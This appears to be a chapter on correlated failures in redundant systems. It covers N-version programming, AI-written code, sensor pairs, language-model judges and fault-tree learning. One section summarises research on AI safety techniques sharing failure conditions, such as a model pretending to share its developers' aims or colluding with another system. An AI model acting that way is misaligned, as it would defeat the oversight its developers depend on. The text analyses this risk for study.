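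Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal and agreed not to discuss it. They had 15 sample inputs with the correct answers. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted. Each run produced 241 results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

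The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

To find out how many such inputs to expect under independence, take each version's own failure rate and calculate $P_0$, the probability that no version fails on an input, and $P_1$, the probability that exactly one does. The probability of a coincident failure is then $P = 1 - P_0 - P_1$. For $n$ inputs, of which $K$ produced coincident failures, the test statistic is

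$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}.$$

If the versions failed independently, their failure rates would imply about 126 coincident failures, a tenth of the actual number. The statistic $z$, which measures how many standard deviations separate the actual count from this expected value, was 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

Some pairs failed together far more often than this overall count suggests. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in Irvine, California, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on 0.3 inputs. They failed together on 323, so version 20 failed every time version 8 did, which is the maximum that the Fréchet bounds allow.

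The programmers' mistakes explain only some of this. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but it made two versions fail together on only eight inputs. More than one programmer also forgot that three points in a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. One version failed 231 times as a result and another 37 times, and all 37 were among the 231.

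Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that apparently unrelated errors had this effect, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution. A reviewer who compares two programs and finds no common mistake therefore can't conclude that they fail independently.

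### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them in an unusually angry tone.

The critics mainly argued that students had written the programs casually for a class and tested them too little, so the experiment had not really used N-version programming. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27 per cent. They admitted that this comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The 200 tests were also only an entry requirement, which the programs faced after the students had finished their own testing.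 The most experienced real-time programmer in the group had made several of the same mistakes as the other students.

The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, and that the UCLA researchers had not published failure rates or tested for independence. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the anti-missile program, and the critics argued that the larger task gave the teams more room to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that the specification was long because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

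Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. He counted the system as failed only if two versions gave the same wrong answer, because a voter can detect the disagreement when their wrong answers differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has failed. Who is right depends on the system. In Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The brake controller has no such safe state, since a car that brakes at every disagreement may be hit from behind.

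The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the main point. NASA ran a larger project in which four universities produced 20 programs, using methods close to those the critics recommended. Its researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

A year before the journal paper appeared, two NASA researchers had worked out why such results were likely. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine all the programs that a population of programmers might write for a given specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. This is the difficulty of the input. With $\pi(x)$ again the probability of meeting $x$ in use, the average program fails with probability

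$$p = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\theta(x).$$

Now pick two programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The last step uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. A variance can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. The rain example in the previous section had the same structure, with kinds of weather in place of inputs. The sensors were independent in each kind of weather but not overall.

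For the brake controller, suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, that each of these causes 10 per cent of the possible programs to fail, and that no program fails on the rest. Then $p$ is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and independence would give a joint failure probability of 0.000001. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher. If one program has failed, the demand must have been hard, so the other program's chance of failing is 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. An analyst could reproduce this with a beta factor of about 0.1, although the two programs share no part. In the car's fault tree, the AND gate for the two controllers would raise the top-event probability from 0.00021 to about 0.00031, compared with 0.000211 if the failures were independent.

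The average failure rate on its own reveals none of this. In every row below, a single program fails with probability 0.001:

| Share of demands that are hard | Programs that fail on each hard demand | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| 0.17% | 60% | 0.0006 | 0.00108 |
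| 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the fourth row, a vote among three programs is slightly worse than one program alone. Most programs are wrong on the hard demands there, so the majority is usually wrong too, and adding more programs makes the vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee consider such cases unlikely. In an example they find more realistic, the average program fails with probability 0.0002 and no input makes more than 10 per cent of programs fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but in this example it takes 17.

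Inputs can differ in difficulty even if the programmers' mistakes have nothing in common. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one reason, which he calls error masking. The brake controller sends its command if the camera or the radar reports a pedestrian. Suppose two versions both mishandle radar reports occasionally, and at unrelated moments. As long as the camera network has detected the pedestrian, neither mistake matters. Both can show only on the 1 per cent of demands where the camera network misses. If the hidden errors have rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the other condition is absent with probability $P_0$, the ratio of actual to independent joint failures is

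$$\frac{e_1 e_2 P_0}{(e_1 P_0)(e_2 P_0)} = \frac{1}{P_0},$$

which for the car is 100. The error rates cancel out, so more careful programming would make both failures rarer but leave the ratio as it is.

The anti-missile specification contains many OR conditions of this kind. Bishop suggests that it may therefore be close to a worst case, and that masking alone could raise joint failures ten- or a hundredfold. This seems a better criticism of the experiment than most of those from UCLA. It doesn't justify assuming independence, though, because nearly every program selects, compares or combines values in ways that can hide an error.

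### Making the teams work differently

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to teams that work separately but in the same way. A manager could also require them to use different languages, algorithms or test methods, which engineers call forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. For a program written with method A and another written with method B, the result is

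$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

This condition is difficult to meet. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard for each method, and 10 per cent of its programs fail on each of those demands. If the two methods have the same hard demands, the probability that both programs fail is 0.0001, as before. If the two sets don't overlap at all, it is zero. If they overlap by 10 per cent, it is 0.00001, which is a tenth of the value for identical sets but still ten times the value under independence. The pair does better than independence only if fewer than one in 100 of the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B.

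Some pairs of faults never cause two programs to fail together. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and off in the programs and measured which ones coincided. In some pairs that never did, one fault always produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0, and the other always produced a 0 where it should have been 1, so at least one program was always correct.

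Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, accept that the failures of two programs could be negatively correlated, but see no current way to justify assuming this for a real system. They still expect forced diversity to help, because two methods are unlikely to have exactly the same hard inputs. The benefit holds only if the methods are about equally good. If method B produces much worse programs than method A, two programs written with A can be safer than one written with each, however different the methods are. Littlewood and colleagues also show that the advantage is not guaranteed in a majority vote among three programs.

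### Programs written by AI

Cost has always limited N-version programming, since every extra version needs another team. AI coding agents, which plan, write and test programs with little supervision, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 language models, in five agent systems, to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Most of the others produced no usable program.

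Of the 48 admitted versions, 27 never failed on the million inputs, compared with six of 27 in 1986. But at least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if versions failed independently ($z = 29.20$). Changing the language or the agent system didn't remove the dependence. There were 146 pairs in which the versions were written in different languages and both failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

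One geometrical error caused most of this. Two of the 15 conditions ask about the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form a long, flat triangle. This looks like an ordinary mistake in geometry, which the models may well have picked up from similar training data. Ron and colleagues instead attribute such errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity did cause a smaller group of failures, where two correct ways of measuring an angle gave different results after rounding.

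The agents had not come closer to independence, even though the count of 429 is only 3.7 times the expected number, against about ten times in 1986. This statistic counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or twenty. The averages that Ron and colleagues report imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, whereas in 1986 no input made more than eight versions fail.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. Without the version that failed 10,469 times, the single versions would have averaged about 173 failures. Of the groups, 68 per cent never failed, only moderately more than the 56 per cent of single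 versions that never failed.

One specification can't show whether this pattern is typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. The remaining programs voted in groups of three or five, and a group solved a problem only if its majority was right on every test. To measure the benefit, Nogueira and colleagues divided the actual gain by the gain that independence would have given:

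$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}.$$

The average reliability $R$ was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, groups of five would have reached roughly 0.95. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so the two extra votes hardly improved it.

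It depended mostly on the choice of models:

| Group members | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking for an unconventional solution therefore helped little, but switching to another model recovered much of what was lost by using one model repeatedly. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 in groups of five. Failures coincided more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model.

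Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw because they evaluated a grid by its overall dimensions instead of checking how its cells connected.

The study left out the largest models of its time and excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the programs it started from. Newer models probably make fewer errors on such tasks, but the remaining errors need not be independent. In both 2026 studies, many programs were flawless, and the failures of the others still clustered.

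### What redundancy is still worth

The two versions of the anti-missile experiment allow a rough comparison between students and coding agents, though their random inputs were not identical. The figures are average failures per million inputs, and those for independent failures follow from the versions' individual failure rates:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single version | 702 | 387 |
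| Majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The students' groups of three failed 19 times less often than their single programs, but 34 times more often than if the programs had failed independently. The agents wrote better single programs than the students, but their groups did worse because so many versions contained the same error. Bishop reports gains between the students' and the agents' for later experiments with human teams. Voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of 4 in the NASA project and by a factor of 13 in a flight-control experiment that had stricter development rules, more testing and fewer faults shared between versions.

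Redundancy improves reliability on average, sometimes greatly, but it does not guarantee an improvement in any particular system. In the NASA project, more than half of the possible groups of three masked every failure, while a tenth reduced failures by 20 per cent or less. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the 1986 groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A single version may even be the best choice. None of the combinations Nogueira and colleagues tried was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

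With human programmers, the money for a second version could instead pay for more testing of the first. Aircraft makers have disagreed about which is better. Airbus used separately written programs in the flight controls of the A320 and its successors, but did not rely on them for certification. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the contact between software and system engineers that helps find mistakes in the requirements. Separate teams offer little protection against such mistakes, since every version can correctly implement the same wrong requirement.

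For the brake controller, an analyst can keep the second program in the fault tree but should replace the product of the two failure rates with a measured joint rate. This rate is easier to measure for software than for hardware, because the car maker can run both programs on the same million simulated demands before selling any cars. In the example where 1 per cent of demands are hard, that test would produce about 100 joint failures instead of the one expected under independence. As with the sensors, the test must include the hard demands. Someone must also know the correct response to each demand, because comparing the programs only with each other would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way.

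## Do different learned models fail independently?

The car maker could also buy a second camera network from another supplier and let the car brake if either network reports a pedestrian. The two networks can't share a programmer's misreading of a specification, because nobody writes their rules for recognising people, but they can still learn the same weakness. Measurements on image classifiers, driving sensors and language models all show more shared errors than we would expect if the models failed independently, though how many more varies widely.

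### Why trained models share errors

Training data are the most obvious shared cause of failure. If both suppliers train on the same public recordings, and these show few people in wheelchairs, both networks have few examples from which to learn to detect them. Missing labels can also cause shared failures. If annotators skipped pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars, both networks learn to ignore such pedestrians, and a test set with the same gaps in its labels would not reveal the misses.

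Suppliers also tend to choose from a few successful architectures, and may start from the same pretrained network. Finally, some inputs, such as a person in dark clothes against a dark wall, are hard for any camera network, and would be hard even if the two suppliers had nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this kind of difficulty for programs.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, architectures and starting weights. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. A training objective designed to reduce the average correlation could bring it to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different sensors, simulated with different views of three-dimensional digits, worked better,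 but their errors were still not independent.

If the second camera network also misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and the two networks' misses have a correlation of 0.60, both would miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.006, compared with 0.0001 under independence. The second network would detect about 40 per cent of the pedestrians the first one misses, which may justify its price, but an analyst who multiplied the miss rates would expect it to detect 99 per cent. The experiments used small, simple images, so the correlation for real pedestrian detectors could be higher or lower.

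### Cameras paired with lidar or radar

Sensors that work on different physical principles should fail more independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) estimates that two independent sensing systems, each only as good as a human driver, would fail together 50,000 times less often than the driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends approximate independence even for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both, it argues, but the camera will then miss objects while the lidar reports objects that aren't there. Example scenes in *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset from roadside sensors, are evidence against this argument. Raindrops weaken the laser echoes, and even a high-resolution lidar can miss nearby objects.

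Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, counted joint misses directly. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns below follow from their counts:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Error correlation |
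|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.31 |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

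The correlation for pedestrians is close to the 0.3 invented earlier for the braking system, but we can't assume it applies there. It was measured between a camera and a lidar, whereas the braking system uses a camera and a radar. The detectors also missed about half of the pedestrians, because the count includes distant and half-hidden people in single frames. The car's sensors miss one or two in a hundred, and these rarer misses may coincide more often or less often than those in the study.

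Correlation rises steadily with distance. Far objects cover few pixels and return few laser points, so distance makes both detectors worse at once. Even the lowest correlation in the table, 0.16, would raise the braking system's top-event probability from 0.00021 to about 0.0024.

Radar seems to have a similar problem at long range. In *CLOCs-R* (2026), a study of detection by camera, lidar and radar, the camera detector located 97 per cent of real cars within 30 metres accurately and with reasonable confidence, but 8 per cent at 100 to 200 metres. At that longer range, 62 per cent of the real cars that the lidar detector reported had a radar return nearby, but so did 39 per cent of the lidar detector's false detections, so the radar did little to tell them apart.

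Both detectors miss a bicycle twice as often as a car, yet their errors are less correlated for bicycles, because the camera sometimes finds small objects that return too few laser points for the lidar to detect them. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that joint misses are rare. Cao and colleagues had too few examples of very unusual objects to draw conclusions about them.

They also left out weather and light, because a label for a whole scene can't explain why a camera finds one pedestrian in the rain and misses the next. But a safety analyst doesn't need that explanation. Scene labels would be enough to count the joint misses in rain and compare them with those in dry weather.

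Without such counts, we have to reason from how single sensors behave. A change in conditions creates dependence only if it affects both sensors. Darkness makes the camera worse but hardly affects lidar, as the night scenes in *RESOLVE* illustrate. *RICCARDO* (2025) reports that adding radar to a camera detector significantly improved detection at night. Darkness should therefore make joint misses more frequent because the camera misses more, but it shouldn't add much correlation. Heavy rain is more worrying because it weakens the camera and the lidar together. These studies report results for single sensors or combined systems, so they don't show how large either effect is.

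The braking system's AND gate is also valid only if the radar can trigger the brake regardless of what the camera detects. Many cars instead merge the sensor data before deciding, so bad data from one sensor can corrupt the result. *RAF* (2026) tested three ways of adding a camera to detectors that already used lidar and radar. When the whole camera image was obscured, two of the three performed worse than lidar and radar alone. An AND gate can't describe such a system, because the failure of one sensor can make the system miss a pedestrian that the others would have detected.

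Some faults affect the merging step and leave the sensors intact. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives as examples a frozen or delayed frame and a calibration error that shifts one sensor's measurements relative to another's. With a calibration error, each sensor still appears healthy on its own. The analyst can at least draw these faults as separate basic events.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

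Language models provide far more data on shared errors, because hundreds of them have answered the same questions. These results matter wherever one model checks another's work, because an error gets through only if both models make it, as at an AND gate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on the HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of these cases on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent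 for random choice.

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture; on HuggingFace, each link added about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for these links. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time. Better models get the easier questions right, so their remaining errors are probably concentrated in questions that have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

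This measure differs from the error correlation, because two models could choose the same wrong answer whenever both fail and still rarely fail together. Matching wrong answers matter in a vote, where they can defeat the right one, but not in the braking system, where all that matters is whether both models miss.

### When accuracy matters more than diversity

A common remedy is to take the second model from a different family, meaning a different developer's series of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true, and the researchers measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They took each model's verdict either from its answer or from a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations.

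With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The joint-probability formula explains how this can happen, because diversity reduces only its correlation term and not the product of the error rates. In this table the error rates are invented, though 20 per cent is close to the average for the first type of probe:

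| Error rates of the two models | Error correlation | Product of error rates | Correlation term | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% and 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

A more diverse partner helps a little if it is equally accurate, but almost all of the benefit disappears if its error rate is five points higher. A partner from the same family with half the error rate helps much more. The experiment resembled the third row because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average.

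Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared probes with the models' own answers. At equal acceptance rates, probes reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from the product of the error rates, which fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7.

The case for preferring accuracy is weaker when errors are rare. For the car's two sensors, the correlation term accounts for nearly all of the joint miss rate. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent 27 per cent of the joint misses, while halving the camera network's miss rate at an unchanged correlation would prevent 30 per cent. A designer of a very reliable system therefore has more reason to look for diversity than someone choosing between two mediocre checkers.

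Measuring shared errors normally requires the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues obtained a lower limit without them by asking models about contradictory pairs of claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, the typical share of false claims among those both models accepted was between 8 and 37 per cent, and the lower limit from contradictions was 2 to 11 per cent. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a well-trained model is most likely to be wrong.

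### What a vote gains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. With $k$ judges and an average error correlation $\bar r$ between pairs, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

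$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli calculated that a vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent of the pairs, but the actual vote was right on 72 per cent. On the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

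Sentence difficulty, measured by how much people disagree, explains surprisingly little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among sentence pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The models evidently have difficulties that people don't share. Models from different companies have some of these difficulties in common, since the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from two different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

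Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar result for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Across these studies, a vote barely matched the best single model or did worse:

| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
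| Choosing the likelier explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing the vote with the best single model slightly understates the benefit of voting, because someone has to know the right answers to identify the best model. The 15 models in the legal test averaged 74.6 per cent, so the vote improved on a randomly chosen model by almost ten points, though four of the models still did better than the vote. If the models had failed independently, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Instead, when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

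At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the models collectively contain the knowledge to answer the questions, but that no vote can recover the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because 15 random guesses on a question with four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examines the questions that every model gets wrong, because neither a vote among the models' answers nor a program that picks one of them can be right on those questions. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1 per cent. Its predictions were accurate for two models and became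 steadily worse as the group grew. As with redundant hardware, correlations between pairs are not enough to estimate how often all the components fail together, so an analyst who puts several learned components under one AND gate has to count the cases in which they all fail.

Seventeen failures is a small sample, and some may be grading errors. The best model scored only 83.6 per cent on a test where leading models had already passed 95 per cent in 2025, and Chen acknowledges that automatic grading can penalise long-winded answers. If the grader rejects a correct answer from every model, it is a common cause of failures that are only apparent.

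Multiple-choice tests are also a poor guide to how often a group of models will fail together on open-ended work. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them got the same ten questions wrong.

Voting can still help if the models are about equally accurate. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On the harder of two tests, a group's vote scored ten points below its best member on average, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

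Asking one model the same question repeatedly provides even less protection. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers, each from a single model to one graduate-level science question. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Newer models than GPT-4.1 will be right more often, but a model that has learned a wrong answer will still tend to repeat it.

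### Safety techniques with shared failure conditions

AI developers also rely on redundancy when they combine several techniques to stop a model from causing harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether such techniques would fail under the same conditions. They reason about how each technique works but do not measure failure rates or correlations.

They begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001 if the failures are independent, and 0.1 if the techniques always fail together. Even a modest shared cause has a large effect. If a tenth of each technique's failure probability comes from one condition that defeats them all, the probability that all ten fail is about 0.01, a hundred million times the independent figure. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly lower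 it.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI system rates highly, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In their assessment, five conditions could defeat all three:

- Capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
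- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

If this is right, using all three techniques gives much less protection than one would expect from three. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, seems to complement representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, while representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge and involves no second system that the model could collude with. Dangerous generalisation could still cause both to fail. It could do the same to every other technique in the comparison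 except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

Dung and Mai call these judgements highly exploratory and uncertain. They are inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems. In their summary table, they mark it as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also shows only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. Two techniques could share five conditions and still rarely fail together if the conditions are unlikely.

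An analyst could still use the list to draw a fault tree. Each shared condition would become one basic event that feeds the branches of all the techniques it can defeat, like the power supply that feeds both of the car's sensors. The tree would show which conditions are dangerous on their own, but experts would have to estimate its probabilities until someone tests the techniques together.

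## How is a fault tree learned from failure data, and how well does that work?

An algorithm can learn a fault tree from a system's operating records by turning the combinations of faults that made the system fail into gates. Researchers have shown that this works on small simulated systems with clean records, but it is much less certain to work on real ones. Even a learned tree with the right gates can give the wrong probability. In the braking example below, the algorithm recovers the tree that the engineers drew, but that tree underestimates the risk by a factor of 21.

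### From records to gates

The input is a table with a column for every basic event and one for the top event. A 1 means that the event occurred. Suppose a fleet of cars has logged ten million demands, and the two sensors' misses have the error correlation of 0.3 used earlier:

| Row | Camera network misses (C) | Radar misses (R) | Brake fails (B) | Car fails to brake | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
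| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,743,900 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 156,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 44,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Data-Driven Fault Tree Modeling for Reliability Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lazarova-Molnar, Niloofar and Barta, 2020) gives a simple rule for extracting the minimal cut sets. The rule keeps only the rows in which the system failed, here rows 4, 5 and 6, and lists what had failed in each, which gives {C, R}, {B} and {C, B}. It then saves the smallest set, {B}, and deletes every other set that contains it, here {C, B}. Repeating this step with the remaining set saves {C, R}, so the minimal cut sets are {B} and {C, R}. Joining them with an OR gate gives the engineers' tree.

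The algorithm does not use the last column to build the tree. It would have produced the same tree if both sensors had missed the same pedestrian 2,000 times, the number expected under independence, instead of 44,000 times. An analyst who then makes the usual assumption of independence gets the familiar failure probability of 0.00021, or 2,100 failures in ten million demands, while the table contains 44,100. The count in row 4 is all the analyst needs to correct this, but the extraction rule discards it.

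The rule also does not tolerate errors in the log. If a single demand on which only the camera network missed were logged as a failure to brake, {C} would become a cut set and replace {C, R}. The calculated top-event probability would rise to 0.01001, about 48 times the figure from the correct tree. A missing row can make the probability too low. Without row 5, {C, B} would remain a cut set, and a brake failure would matter in the tree only when the camera network also missed.

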